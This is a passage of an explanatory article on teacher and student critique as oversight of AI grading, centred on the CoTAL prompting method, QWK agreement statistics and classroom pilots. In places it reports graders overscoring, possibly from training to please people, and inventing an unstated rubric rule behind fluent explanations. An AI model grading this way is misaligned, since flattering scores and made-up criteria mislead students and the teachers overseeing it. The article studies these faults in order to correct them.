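# Teacher and student critique as human oversight of AI feedback in classrooms

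## What is AI feedback in classrooms, and what would it mean to oversee it?

AI feedback in classrooms is the use of software to score students' work and write comments on it. The software is now usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce new text in response to written instructions. Teachers use these models on short answers and essays, and some tools show their comments directly to students. A wrong score or misleading comment can lead a student to relearn the wrong thing, so someone has to be able to notice errors and act on them, which is roughly what people mean by human oversight. One way to provide it is for teachers and students to critique samples of the tool's output and for its designers to revise the tool in response.

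Most of this work concerns formative assessment, in which students do a task during teaching that shows what they understand, so that they and the teacher can act on it. A final exam is summative, meaning that it records what a student achieved, usually too late for anyone to teach differently. *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI* (Prompiengchai, Narreddy and Joordens, 2025) describes the purpose of formative assessment as helping people understand where learners are going, where they are now and how to move them forward. A score alone helps only with where they are now, so the comment has to explain where they are going and how to get there.

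### One answer, from pupil to score

A research group at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee runs a three-week middle-school unit in which students redesign a schoolyard to reduce rainwater runoff. The group also built CoTAL, a method for scoring the students' written answers with OpenAI's model GPT-4. *CoTAL* (Cohn, T S and colleagues, 2025) includes one question and an answer to it. In the question, a fictional student named Morgan has tested two schoolyard designs, but with a different amount of rainfall in each test. Students must explain whether Morgan can tell from these tests which design is better.

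One student said no. "Morgan has different inches of rainfall," the student explained, "which means that it is not equal or fair."

To score this answer, a teacher needs a rubric, the written criteria that say what an answer must contain to earn each point. Under the rubric for Morgan's question, "yes" earns 0, a "no" without reasons earns 1, and a "no" on the grounds that the designs break the project's constraints earns 2. Pointing out the unequal rainfall earns 3, and adding that this makes the comparison unfair earns 4. Our student's answer earns 4, but it would have earned 3 if it had stopped at the word "rainfall".

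Even a rubric this short leaves room for argument. Two of the researchers disagreed about whether students who wrote about constraints in general, without naming one, should get the 2 points. They decided to award them. Cohn and colleagues call such a case a sticking point, a kind of answer on which human scorers, or the model and the humans, repeatedly disagree.

The model receives all this as a prompt, the text sent with each answer. A CoTAL prompt contains instructions, the question, the rubric, some background on the curriculum and a list of guidelines. It also contains few-shot examples, which are scored sample answers for the model to imitate. For a question like Morgan's, the researchers include at least one example of every possible score. Changing the prompt changes the model's behaviour without retraining. Because the prompt is in ordinary English, a teacher with no programming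 experience can read it and object to it.

The answer about inches of rainfall is one of those few-shot examples, and the researchers attached a short piece of reasoning to it. The reasoning quotes the student's "no", then the phrase about rainfall, then the phrase about fairness, and matches each to what the rubric requires before awarding the 4. When a new answer arrives, the model follows the same pattern and writes its reasons before its score, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The order matters because a language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so a score that comes last can depend on the reasons before it.

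Those written reasons, as read by a teacher or student, are the scoring explanation. It is easy to read too much into them, because the explanation is part of the text the model generates and, as Cohn and colleagues note, does not expose the model's internal workings. A teacher can check whether the quoted words appear in the answer and satisfy the rubric, but cannot tell from reading the explanation whether the model reached its score because of them.

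### How many teachers use AI to grade

Grading is one of teachers' less common uses of AI. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covered 545 American teachers in April and May 2026, of whom 62% had used AI for work. Only 15% of those users, or about 9% of all the teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reported a higher figure from a year earlier, with 16% of American teachers using AI tools to grade at least once a month, compared with 37% for preparing lessons. Gallup's question mentioned adaptive learning systems as well as chatbots, so its respondents may have counted grading software that the Ipsos respondents did not think of as AI. The share of American teachers who use AI for grading seems to be between 9% and 16%.

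Figures from elsewhere are at the low end of that range. The NEU's *State of education*, a survey by a British teachers' union, found that 76% of teachers used AI in their daily work and 7% used it for marking. *Teaching for today's world*, the OECD's report on an international survey of lower secondary teachers, found that about a third had used AI, and 26% of those had used it to assess or grade. The OECD survey dates from 2024, and the OECD thinks use has probably grown since.

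Overall growth in educators' use of AI has stalled, at least in the United States. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that use held steady over the past year. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports that 59% of American school educators used AI tools last year, close to Gallup's 2025 figure for teachers. If AI grading spreads there, it will probably spread among teachers who already use AI for something else. School systems can also introduce AI feedback themselves. Singapore's education ministry has built a Short Answer Feedback Assistant into its national learning platform, which the OECD says gives students immediate comments on what they have written.

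Teachers who grade with AI mostly work out the rules for themselves. Malek Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, report a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers from early 2026, in which 58% had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had received some, 54% said the guidance neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice. Gallup also found students divided, with 39% willing to let teachers use AI for tasks such as grading and 31% opposed.

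### Correcting one result, or changing the tool

The obvious safeguard is per-answer review, in which the teacher reads every score and comment before the student does and changes whatever is wrong. A specialist interviewed by Fortune (2025) similarly recommends that teachers keep the final grading decision and that students have a way to tell them when the grading looks too harsh or inconsistent.

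Per-answer review protects the student whose answer is being reviewed, but the work grows with the number of answers. The Vanderbilt group's later system, Inquizzitor, scores answers and then discusses them with the student. *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Cohn, Rayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 104 sixth-graders, who completed 282 assessments over three tasks and received feedback within hours, where earlier classes had waited weeks. If a teacher had to read all 282 answers before students received feedback, much of the time saved would be lost. Skimming them would leave the teacher prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

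Per-answer review has another limit, however diligent the teacher is, because it corrects grades without correcting the model. Suppose a model repeatedly deducts points from students who list three correct rules in an unexpected order. A teacher can restore each student's points, but the model will keep making the same mistake, including in other classrooms where nobody may be checking.

The critique loop addresses the cause of an error. Teachers and students criticise samples of the model's output, and the question, rubric or prompt changes in response. The change benefits every later answer, including those no teacher will read. CoTAL is a worked-out version of this loop. In the example, it would be enough to add one line to the prompt telling the model to ignore the order of the rules. The CoTAL prompt for a task of this kind contains such a line, although human scorers based it on their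 own discussions, before any classroom complaint.

The critique loop's weaknesses are nearly the reverse of those of per-answer review. Revising the prompt doesn't correct wrong scores already given, unless someone goes back to them. People review only a sample of answers, so they miss errors outside it. Each revision also affects every later answer, so a bad one can cause regressions, where an answer that was scored correctly before the revision is scored incorrectly after it. A school could sensibly want both practices, with per-answer review for results that matter to a particular student and the critique loop for recurring mistakes. Whether either would satisfy a legal duty of oversight is a separate question.

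The critique loop borrows from participatory design, also called co-design, in which the people who will use or be affected by a tool share in decisions about it. This takes more than a questionnaire, which designers are free to ignore, and people in the field have long disagreed about how much sharing really happens. In the Vanderbilt project, two middle-school teachers and about 500 students have helped shape the curriculum over five years. Some of the teachers' requests for Inquizzitor would be hard to guess from a laboratory. For example, according to Cohn and colleagues, they asked that it keep its scores when students pressed for better ones.

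### Measuring agreement with human scorers

Checking whether a model's scores are right is simpler than criticising its explanations, and should come first. Researchers usually have people and the model score the same set of answers, then measure how well the two sets of scores agree. The percentage of exact matches is a poor measure because it treats small and large errors alike and overstates the accuracy of a model that gives nearly everyone the most common score.

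The usual remedy is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Its formula is

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here *k* is the number of possible scores. *O* is the number of answers that the human scored *i* and the model scored *j*. *E* is the number expected by chance if the human and the model each gave every score as often as they actually did, but without regard to the answers. The weight *w* is zero when the two scores match and grows with the square of the difference between them. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

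Take ten answers scored from 0 to 2:

| | Model gives 0 | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Human gives 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Human gives 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Eight of the ten scores match. The model scored one answer one point higher than the rubric warrants and another one point lower. With three possible scores, a one-point miss has a weight of 1/4 and a two-point miss has a weight of 1, so the observed disagreement is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

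The chance figure comes from multiplying each row total by each column total and dividing by ten. The human gave four 0s and the model gave two 2s, so chance alone would produce 4 × 2 / 10 = 0.8 answers with a human 0 and a model 2, which count at full weight. Weighting and adding the expected counts for all six kinds of disagreement, row by row, gives 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.225 + 0.15 + 0.9 + 0.375 = 2.95. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5/2.95, or 0.83.

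If the overscored answer receives a 2 instead of a 1, eight of the ten scores still match, but the observed disagreement rises to 1.25. The disagreement expected by chance rises too, to 3.25, because the model now gives fewer 1s and more 2s. QWK falls to 1 − 1.25/3.25, or 0.62. A model that gave all ten students a 1 would never miss by more than a point, but its QWK would be 0 because of the correction for chance.

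One changed score moved the result by a fifth, which is a reason to be wary of small test sets. With 50 test answers per task, Cohn and colleagues measured a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.91 for Inquizzitor's final prompt on the engineering task, give or take about 0.10. QWK can also be high despite many small errors. On another task, about rainfall and absorption, it was a near-perfect 0.96, yet the model gave exactly the human score on only 72% of the answers, so about 14 students in 50 would have received a different score from a person.

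QWK also assumes the human scores are correct. If the scorers share a misreading of the rubric, a model that reproduces it will get a high QWK.

The QWK formula also doesn't include the explanation, so QWK stays the same however poor the explanation is. Suppose the model gives the student who wrote about Morgan's rainfall the correct 4, but explains that the student described the effect on runoff, which the student never mentioned. The score counts as a perfect match, even though the reason given for it is false. The explanation could also be true but copy the rubric's phrasing, which an eleven-year-old may not follow. Or it could be true and clear, but only tell a student with 3 points that the answer met the criteria for 3 points, without explaining how to earn the fourth.

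Other measures do not yet fill the gap. Prompiengchai and colleagues judge that current metrics capture formative feedback poorly, for example by failing to separate comments on the task from comments on how a student approaches it. Cohn and colleagues could compare Inquizzitor's scores with human scores, but they had no answer key for the 3,413 messages it sent to students, so they had to devise a separate rating of how faithfully each message followed the teaching aims in the prompt. In CoTAL, the researchers showed the output to teachers and students, its intended users. Teachers judge whether the scores are accurate and the explanations are sound and clear. Cohn and colleagues report that students often talk about the tone and whether the explanation helped them understand.

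## How does the critique loop work, step by step?

CoTAL (Chain-of-Thought Prompting + Active Learning) has three phases, though its name describes only the second. In Phase I, teachers and researchers write the questions and rubrics. In Phase II, researchers score a sample of answers by hand and build a prompt that brings the model's scores close to their own. Phase III is the critique and the revisions that follow from it. All the published scoring results come from Phase II.

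### Phase I: from a skill to a question

Phase I involves no language model. Teachers and researchers use evidence-centred design, an approach from educational testing that starts from the skill being tested. They decide what they want to know about a student, then what the student would have to write or do to show it. Then they write a question likely to draw out that evidence. The rubric lists the evidence and assigns points to it.

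Morgan's question assesses whether students can recognise a fair test, in which both designs face the same conditions. Students show this by objecting to the unequal rainfall, so the question has to include an unfair comparison without drawing attention to it. Students see figures such as rainfall, cost and runoff for each design and must work out which ones matter. Asking for a definition of a fair test would make scoring easier, but a student could pass by memorising a sentence.

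The rubric follows the same logic. The top two scores go to students who mention the rainfall, and a 2 goes to those who show a related skill, checking designs against constraints. Oddly, a student who answers "yes" and then talks sensibly about cost and runoff gets 0, while one who answers "no" with no explanation gets 1. This scoring is defensible if the question is only about fair tests, but a teacher could reasonably object, and Phase III is the time to do so.

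The curriculum has seven formative assessments, and Cohn and colleagues tested CoTAL on three of them. Morgan's question is the Engineering Task. In the Rules Task, students write three rules for what happens to rainwater when rainfall is below, equal to or above the ground's absorption limit. Each rule earns one point for the condition, one for the amount absorbed and one for the runoff, so the task is worth nine points. For example, a student earns three points for writing that when rainfall equals the limit, absorption equals rainfall and runoff is zero. In the Debugging Task, students read a faulty program by a fictional classmate and earn one point for each of its five errors they find.

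Work on a rubric helps the model as well as the human scorers. Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Scoring Processes* that language models often take shortcuts when they grade, skipping the reasoning people expect of a grader. Detailed rubrics that reflected how people grade made the models more accurate.

### Phase II: from human agreement to a prompt

The human scorers have to agree with each other before anyone writes a prompt. Two researchers independently scored a random 20% of the answers to each task, then discussed where their scores differed. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as QWK does but counts even a small difference in scores as a full disagreement. CoTAL requires a kappa of at least 0.70, and scorers who fall short must repeat the process with another sample. The two researchers reached 0.861 on the Rules Task, 0.844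 on Morgan's question and 0.740 on the Debugging Task.

One researcher then scored the remaining answers alone, so most of the "human scores" in the results are one person's judgement, made just after learning where a colleague disagreed. The researchers also set aside about a fifth of the answers as a test set. They excluded any answer they had discussed, so that the final test of the model used only answers that had played no part in building the prompt.

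The points scorers disagreed on in these discussions are useful for writing the prompt, because a scored example can teach the model a decision like the one about unnamed constraints. The prompt also includes easy examples that both scorers agreed on from the start. When a rubric has separate points, as in the Rules Task, the researchers include at least one answer that earns each point and one that does not.

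The prompt also supplies context the model would otherwise lack. The faulty program in the Debugging Task is a picture, so the researchers rewrote it as text. Students doing that task also referred to "the third rule", meaning a rule from the earlier Rules Task, so the researchers had to explain the connection.

The last step of Phase II is active learning. In machine learning, this term usually means having a person label the examples most likely to improve a model, instead of random ones. In CoTAL, only the prompt changes. The researchers run the prompt on validation answers, which are scored answers they have not used as examples or in the final test. They pick out the wrong scores, check whether the model tends to overscore or underscore, and read its explanations to find the most common reasoning error. Then they choose one answer that shows this error, write out the correct reasoning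 and add it to the prompt.

### Why only one corrective example

The reason for correcting only one mistake out of the whole set goes back to an earlier version of the method. Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues (2024) tried that version in *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses*, using data from 270 students on three questions from the same curriculum. The questions concerned a fictional student's diagram of rainwater, with arrows for rainfall, absorption and runoff. The researchers added several corrective examples for each question.

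The corrections sometimes made scoring worse. In the diagram, the runoff arrow pointed uphill, and students could earn a point by saying so. The model also gave that point to students who said the arrows in general should change direction, although only the runoff arrow was wrong. The researchers added an example to the prompt to correct this, along with others for the same question. On the test answers, QWK rose from 0.79 to 0.90 for the question as a whole but fell from 0.84 to 0.75 for the runoff arrow. The researchers attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt suited the answers they had corrected at the expense of new ones.

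Another correction failed because it introduced new errors. The second question asked for two things that the diagram did well, and one student pointed to the arrow for the amount of absorption. The student may well have understood that the size of an arrow stood for a quantity of water. But the absorption arrow was larger than the rainfall arrow, and more water can't be absorbed than falls as rain. The human scorers therefore withheld the point, while the model awarded it. When the researchers wrote reasoning to correct this, the model began to give wrong scores to answers that it had previously scored correctly.

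The human scorers had themselves needed three rounds to agree on this question, compared with one for the third question. Students could choose from more than two correct features, and many answered vaguely or mixed right and wrong statements. The researchers did not change the rubric during the study, but they concluded that both the rubric and the wording of the question needed rewriting. This is a good argument for a loop that can return to Phase I, because adding examples to the prompt is unlikely to help if people cannot agree on what a good answer looks like.

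The 2024 work is also the only one in which the Vanderbilt group tested each part of the prompt separately. The figures below are quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) on the test answers.

| | Rubric, no examples | Scored examples | Examples with reasoning | Corrective examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (1 point) | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Question 2 (4 points) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
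| Question 3 (4 points) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Adding written reasoning to the examples greatly improved agreement on the ambiguous second question but lowered it on the other two. The first question asked only what the different arrow sizes meant, and four plain examples were enough for a perfect result. When the reasoning in the examples was too detailed, the model seemed to rely too heavily on particular words. For example, it treated "because" as proof that a student had reasoned, and it failed to recognise "run off" as "runoff".

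Active learning can also expose mistakes by the human scorers. A researcher who had not been involved in the scoring reviewed all 22 cases where the model and the human scorer disagreed, and agreed with the model in three.

### Morgan's question, from validation to test

What the model wrote about students' answers was less tidy than the reasoning in the researchers' own examples.

On the validation answers, the model kept failing to give 2 points to students who deserved them. These students named particular constraints, such as "cost" or "accessible squares", which the model did not connect with the rubric's line about constraints. The researchers added one such answer to the prompt with corrective reasoning, and accuracy improved.

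One student answered, "Yes. Morgan's second design is better because its cheaper and has less runoff." The model correctly scored this 0, with an explanation that the student had understood the constraints on cost and runoff but had still answered "yes". The explanation is more useful to a teacher than the score alone because it shows that this student can evaluate a design and missed one specific idea. Another student with a 0 may have understood nothing.

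The model was less successful with a student who wrote that Morgan "needs to check how other amounts of rainfall affect her design". It awarded 3 points, as if the student had noticed that the two tests used different rainfall, but the student was only asking for further tests. The model made this mistake even though the researchers had discussed the confusion at length while scoring and had emphasised the distinction in both the rubric and the guidelines.

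A third student said "no" because one design had the better cost and the other had the better absorption. The human scorers agreed that this answer earned 2 points. The model quoted the right part of the answer and wrote that it showed an understanding of the trade-offs, but ruled out 2 points because the student had not mentioned any constraint "by name". The prompt contained no such requirement, and the researchers had decided when they first scored the answers that students did not have to name a constraint. They had also used active learning to show the model that an answer about trade-offs should get 2 points.

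The prompt influences the model's scores but doesn't guarantee them, so someone has to run the new prompt on more answers to find out whether the added line fixed the problem. The third student's case also shows that an explanation can be useful even though it may not reflect how the model reached its score. Any teacher who knew the rubric could tell from the words "by name" what had gone wrong, whereas a score of 1 with no comment would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

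### How well GPT-4 scored the answers

Cohn and colleagues analysed work by 175 sixth-graders, aged 11 and 12, at a public middle school in the southeastern United States. After excluding incomplete work and students who did not consent, they had 158 to 166 answers per task. They used GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the results are best treated as historical. The baseline was GPT-4 producing only scores, without examples, written reasoning or active learning.

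| Task and measure | Baseline | CoTAL |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: average QWK over nine points | 0.826 | 0.916 |
| Rules: QWK of total score | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Rules: wrong totals | 17 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Debugging: average QWK over five points | 0.567 | 0.706 |
| Debugging: QWK of total score | 0.561 | 0.779 |
| Debugging: totals wrong by two or more | 6 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| Engineering: QWK | 0.970 | 0.965 |
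| Engineering: wrong scores | 4 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

The headline gain of 38.9% is the rise in QWK for the total score on the Debugging Task, from 0.561 to 0.779. It does not mean that the model scored 38.9% more answers correctly. Averaged over the five separate points, the gain on the same task was 24.5%, and the equivalent figure for the Rules Task was 10.9%. The Debugging Task also had the most room for improvement because its baseline was so poor.

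For Debugging, writing the program out as text made the prompt so long that GPT-4 had no room for active learning, so the researchers skipped that step. CoTAL's largest gain therefore came from human scoring and the initial prompt, without active learning, one of the two techniques in its name. Some points remained hard, though. QWK for spotting one of the five errors, a block that the fictional classmate had put too late in the program, rose only from 0.178 to 0.404.

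On Morgan's question, the model made half as many errors as the baseline, but its QWK fell slightly. This can happen because QWK weights each error by the square of its size. With five possible scores, a one-point error has a weight of 1/16 and a two-point error has a weight of 4/16. If the baseline's four errors were all one point, they would total 4/16, while one one-point error and one two-point error would total 5/16. The researchers attribute the fall to a single answer that the model missed by more than one point. There was little room for improvement, since the baseline's QWK was already close to the 0.975 between the two human scorers.

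Across the three tasks, the model agreed with the researchers on 94.7% of 550 scores. These scores came from only 97 student answers, apparently because each separate point and each total counted as its own score. The percentage also looks slightly too high. It implies 29 errors, but the errors the researchers report for each task add up to at least 36 if wrong totals count.

On the Rules Task, CoTAL got nearly every separate point right but still gave 10 of the 32 students the wrong total. Students who receive a total may care more about whether it is correct than about the accuracy rate for separate points. Each total depends on nine scoring decisions, and a mistake in any of them can make it wrong. In two cases, the model added up its own points incorrectly, an error that ordinary software could have prevented by calculating the sum.

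Some of the remaining mistakes would be obvious to anyone reading the model's explanation. In the Rules Task, one student correctly set absorption to the absorption limit when rainfall equalled that limit. The model quoted this answer, noted that the rubric accepted either rainfall or the absorption limit, and marked the answer wrong. In the Debugging Task, a student proposed a change to the third rule, which covers rainfall above the limit. The model correctly identified the rule but awarded the point meant for finding an error in a different rule.

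On the Debugging Task, the baseline wrongly awarded 19 points and wrongly withheld only two. CoTAL reduced this ratio to about two to one. Cohn and colleagues suspect that overscoring comes from training language models to please people, and worry that a generous score will confirm a student's misconception. On the Rules Task, however, eight of CoTAL's ten wrong totals were too low.

In later work with models that reason at length before answering, the researchers saw far fewer factual errors, and the models followed the prompt more closely and cited students' answers more reliably. But the researchers still needed several rounds of human scoring, prompt revision and choosing examples. This is plausible because much of Phase II consists of people deciding what they want from an answer, and they still have to do that even if a better model may follow their decisions more faithfully.

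### A similar method without teachers or students

A group at the University of Georgia developed a similar procedure at about the same time, called WRVRT for writing, reviewing, validating, revising and testing (Lee, Latif and colleagues, 2024, *Applying large language models and chain-of-thought for automatic scoring*). A researcher writes a prompt, and experts in education and in AI review it. The researchers then try the prompt on validation answers, revise it until they see no need for further changes, and only then run it on the test answers.

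In the team's own study, a researcher with a background in chemistry education wrote the prompts, and a specialist in school science education, an expert in language models and a doctoral student in computer science reviewed them. The prompts went through three revisions, two after review and one after validation. The team tested six kinds of prompt on 1,650 middle-school students' answers to six science tasks.

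The results help explain why CoTAL emphasizes the rubric so heavily. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 54.9% of answers correctly on average across the tasks. Asking it to think step by step raised this only to 55.3%. When the researchers also supplied the question and the rubric, accuracy reached 68.3%. Adding four scored examples with human-written reasoning brought it to 69.8%. A model can reason step by step without a rubric, but it then lacks the teacher's criteria for scoring the answer. These percentages are not comparable with CoTAL's, partly because Lee and colleagues balanced their test set so that a model could not do well by giving every answer the most common score.

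WRVRT has no equivalent of Phase III. Its experts review the prompt, but no teacher or student takes part. An education specialist can tell whether a prompt represents the rubric properly, but is poorly placed to judge whether a twelve-year-old will understand the resulting comment or use it. Cohn and colleagues present teacher and student input as CoTAL's advantage over WRVRT.

The scoring results cannot support that claim. In Phase II of CoTAL, as in WRVRT, researchers alone wrote and revised the prompts. Teachers contributed to the figures in the table only through the questions and rubrics of Phase I. The Vanderbilt group also did not run a WRVRT prompt on the same answers for comparison. Evidence for what teachers and students add by criticising the output has to come from Phase III.

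### Phase III: critique and revision

In the full design, Phase III begins when the researchers use the prompt in a classroom. They show teachers a sample of the model's scores and explanations, and together they identify what the model does well and badly. They then agree on specific changes to the question, the rubric or the prompt, while trying to preserve what already works. Students critique the model's responses to their own answers.

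A criticism may send the researchers back one step or several, depending on what has to change. If students find the comments too harsh, a new instruction in the prompt may be enough. But if a teacher objects that "yes, because it is cheaper" should earn more than a bare "no" on Morgan's question, the researchers would have to change the rubric, and the existing human scores would no longer match it. They would then have to rescore the affected answers, rewrite some of the examples and test the prompt again. Changing the question itself would take even more work, because they would need a new set of students' answers.

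The published study carried out only part of this loop. The researchers used the model to score answers they had already collected, so the study could not show how the feedback affected students during the unit. For the critique, they interviewed two teachers and held a focus group and survey with 23 students.

The answers that these teachers and students critiqued also came from a different task, the Science Concepts and Reasoning task with the diagram and arrows, on which the group had developed the 2024 version. Their comments therefore concern the same general method, but nobody outside the research team critiqued the scores in the table above. For example, the researchers themselves found the error in which the model marked a student down for not naming a constraint, and we don't know whether a teacher or the student would have caught it.

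Teachers wanted the feedback to suggest next steps, and students wanted more help with improving a wrong answer, so the researchers planned to add model answers and to point out what a student had got right. They left measuring the effect of these revisions to a follow-up study in four classrooms. They also planned to use participatory design in Phase II, which would give people other than the researchers a say in the scoring and the prompt while both were still being developed.

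That would lengthen an already slow process. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that building prompts this way takes a lot of time, particularly during active learning, and that they have not yet established how much work it saves teachers. Each new task needs its own prompt and round of human scoring. The effort is easier to justify for a question that hundreds of students will answer every year than for one a teacher has just written.

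## What do teachers notice when they critique the model?

CoTAL asks teachers to judge whether the model's scores are accurate, its explanations sound and its wording clear. A teacher can check a score by scoring the answer independently and comparing the two. Checking an explanation means tracing its reasoning back to the student's words and the rubric. Judging clarity mostly means guessing how a twelve-year-old will read the wording.

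### The CoTAL interviews

Cohn and colleagues interviewed two teachers who had each taught for more than 20 years, including more than five with the runoff curriculum. The teachers read the model's scores and explanations for several of their own students' answers about the rainwater diagram and said whether they agreed. Both thought the scoring was highly accurate.

One of the teachers also took the test herself. The model gave her 6 out of 9, and she said it had pinpointed and explained her mistakes. The researchers count this in the model's favour, and they may well be right. But she had taught the unit for five years and still lost a third of the points, so the question and the rubric are worth checking too.

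The other teacher liked that the model doesn't know the students and has only their written words to assess. A teacher marking a familiar student's work can think "oh, I know, they meant that" and give credit for something the student never wrote.

The two teachers mostly wanted the model to do more. They wanted it to recommend what a student should study next, mention what the student had got right, and ask questions that would push the student further. For example, one student had written that the three arrow sizes meant three different quantities, and a teacher wanted to follow up by asking what those quantities were. Both teachers also wanted the model to alert the teacher to students who needed help and, in general, to leave the response to the teacher. One added that teachers can't possibly write good feedback for every student, and would rather the model gave it than have students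 get none.

Designers can act on requests like these, but the requests concern what the feedback lacks and give little indication of whether the existing explanations were sound. Cohn and colleagues note that the teachers talked "almost exclusively" about benefits, while the students raised several shortcomings. The paper does not report either teacher disputing a particular score or explanation. The model had scored this task well in 2024, so a handful of answers could easily have contained no mistakes for the teachers to dispute.

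### Accuracy of the scores

Teachers in Washington State were much more critical of the scores. In spring 2025, researchers at the University of Washington ran a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI, a commercial classroom platform. Two papers report on the same teachers, so they count as one piece of evidence. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers the grading tool, and *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole pilot.

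Nineteen teachers used the grading tool with their own classes, mostly in high schools. They set 58 assessments and collected 936 pieces of work. Each teacher chose the task, could have the AI draft a rubric, and reviewed the AI's feedback before returning grades and comments.

A marine biology teacher set an assessment worth 10 points and found that the tool had scored some students out of 20. Other teachers reported that it deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric, or held students to standards beyond their level. One teacher's students asked whether their grades were right, because the comments were so positive and the scores so low. The teachers generally thought the comments were better than the scores. The marine biology teacher called the comments "fairly accurate", and others used them as a first draft, but the teachers decided the final grades themselves.

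It is harder to say how many of the 19 teachers felt this way. Thirteen returned the survey, and 57% of them said the written feedback was clear and actionable. Another 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18%, or about two teachers, called it incorrect or misleading. The published survey results don't cover the scores, so the evidence that teachers distrusted them comes from interviews, group discussions and open-ended replies. When Tian and colleagues sorted these remarks by theme, they filed only two under inconsistent grading, compared with 12 on the usefulness of the feedback and 29 on trouble setting up the tool. The complaints about scores are specific and believable, but they don't show how common the problem was.

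Liu and colleagues also found that trust in the grading was lowest in mathematics and computing and highest in English and Spanish. They argue that a shifting scale does more damage in mathematics and computing because these subjects need precise rubrics and a separate judgement on each question. This is plausible, but the study had only a few teachers in each subject. The records of who taught what are also imperfect, since one paper attributes the remark about positive comments and low scores to an English teacher and the other attributes it to a science teacher.

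The teachers might have distrusted the scores partly because they knew a machine had produced them. In *Human or AI?*, Khan, Liow and Ang (2025) showed 33 Singaporean teachers ten student posters from a university design course, each with three unlabelled sets of scores to choose from. One set came from a grader built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one came from teaching assistants, and one was the average of the two. The teaching assistants' scores were the most popular choice for six posters, the AI's for four, and the average for none.

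On another ten posters, the AI's scores for empathy with the user stayed close to 4 out of 5, while the instructor scores ranged from 2 to 4.5. Scores this consistent are not much use because they hardly separate good work from bad. The AI matched the instructor score for empathy on only two posters, but the teaching assistants did little better, matching it on three. For visual communication, the AI matched the instructor score on five posters and the assistants on four. When teachers reject an AI score on work like this, another person may have rejected it too.

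A model can also be too strict. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a university course in which students write mathematical proofs. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded 30 students' answers to a five-part question. For solution quality, the two assistants chose the same rubric level 87% of the time. The model's choice matched the graduate assistant's 67% of the time and the undergraduate's 63%. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed on 93% of the answers, but the model matched either of them on only 33%.

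In many of these disagreements, the model found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did. It also took off marks when students skipped steps the course allowed them to omit, and sometimes when their approach differed from the instructor's. The CoTAL teacher had praised the model for crediting only what students literally wrote. In the proof course, grading this way led to harsh grades because students and assistants shared conventions about what could be left out. A newer model may reason better about proofs, but it still can't apply a course's own conventions unless the prompt includes them.

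### Soundness of the explanations

The researchers, not the teachers, found the clearest examples of unsound explanations, which come from CoTAL's other tasks. Three of these errors differ in how much a reader must know to catch them.

The contradiction in the Rules Task is the easiest error to catch. The model quoted a correct answer and the rule that allowed it, but did not award the point. A careful reader could notice this without knowing anything about the unit.

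The Debugging Task error, in which a student got credit for a mistake in the wrong rule, is much harder to spot. The model placed the student's rule at line 8 of the faulty program, but that rule begins at line 10. The explanation looks thorough because it cites and quotes a line of code and refers to the rubric. A teacher would need the program open to see that the model had picked the wrong line.

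The invented requirement on Morgan's question, that students mention constraints "by name", is harder to catch for a different reason. Nothing in the student's answer contradicts it, so a teacher has to know that it isn't in the rubric or prompt. A teacher who hadn't read them closely could easily take it for a real rule, and a strict teacher might even approve of it.

The researchers already had a human score for every answer, so they could go straight to the ones the model had scored wrongly and look for the fault in its reasoning. A teacher reading a mix of correct and incorrect scores does not know which are wrong, and reads a fluent argument for each score before having any reason to doubt it. Experiments that plant errors could test whether teachers catch them under those conditions.

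An explanation can also be correct without giving the student what they need. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, a 2026 trial in a large undergraduate course, gave teaching assistants AI suggestions that they could accept, edit or dismiss. They generally found the suggestions accurate and well phrased. They were less happy with the suggestions for near misses, such as when a student used an imprecise version of a technical term, because these were too generic to help. This weakness followed from the designers' sensible instruction that the AI stick closely to the rubric and not reveal the answer.

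### Clarity of the wording

When teachers change the wording of a comment, they usually make it shorter. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 AI comments drafted for 117 teachers, many of them Brazilian. The teacher first marked an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The model then drafted a comment, which the teacher could send, edit or rewrite. Because the teachers had already judged whether the answer was correct, their edits mostly concern the comment itself.

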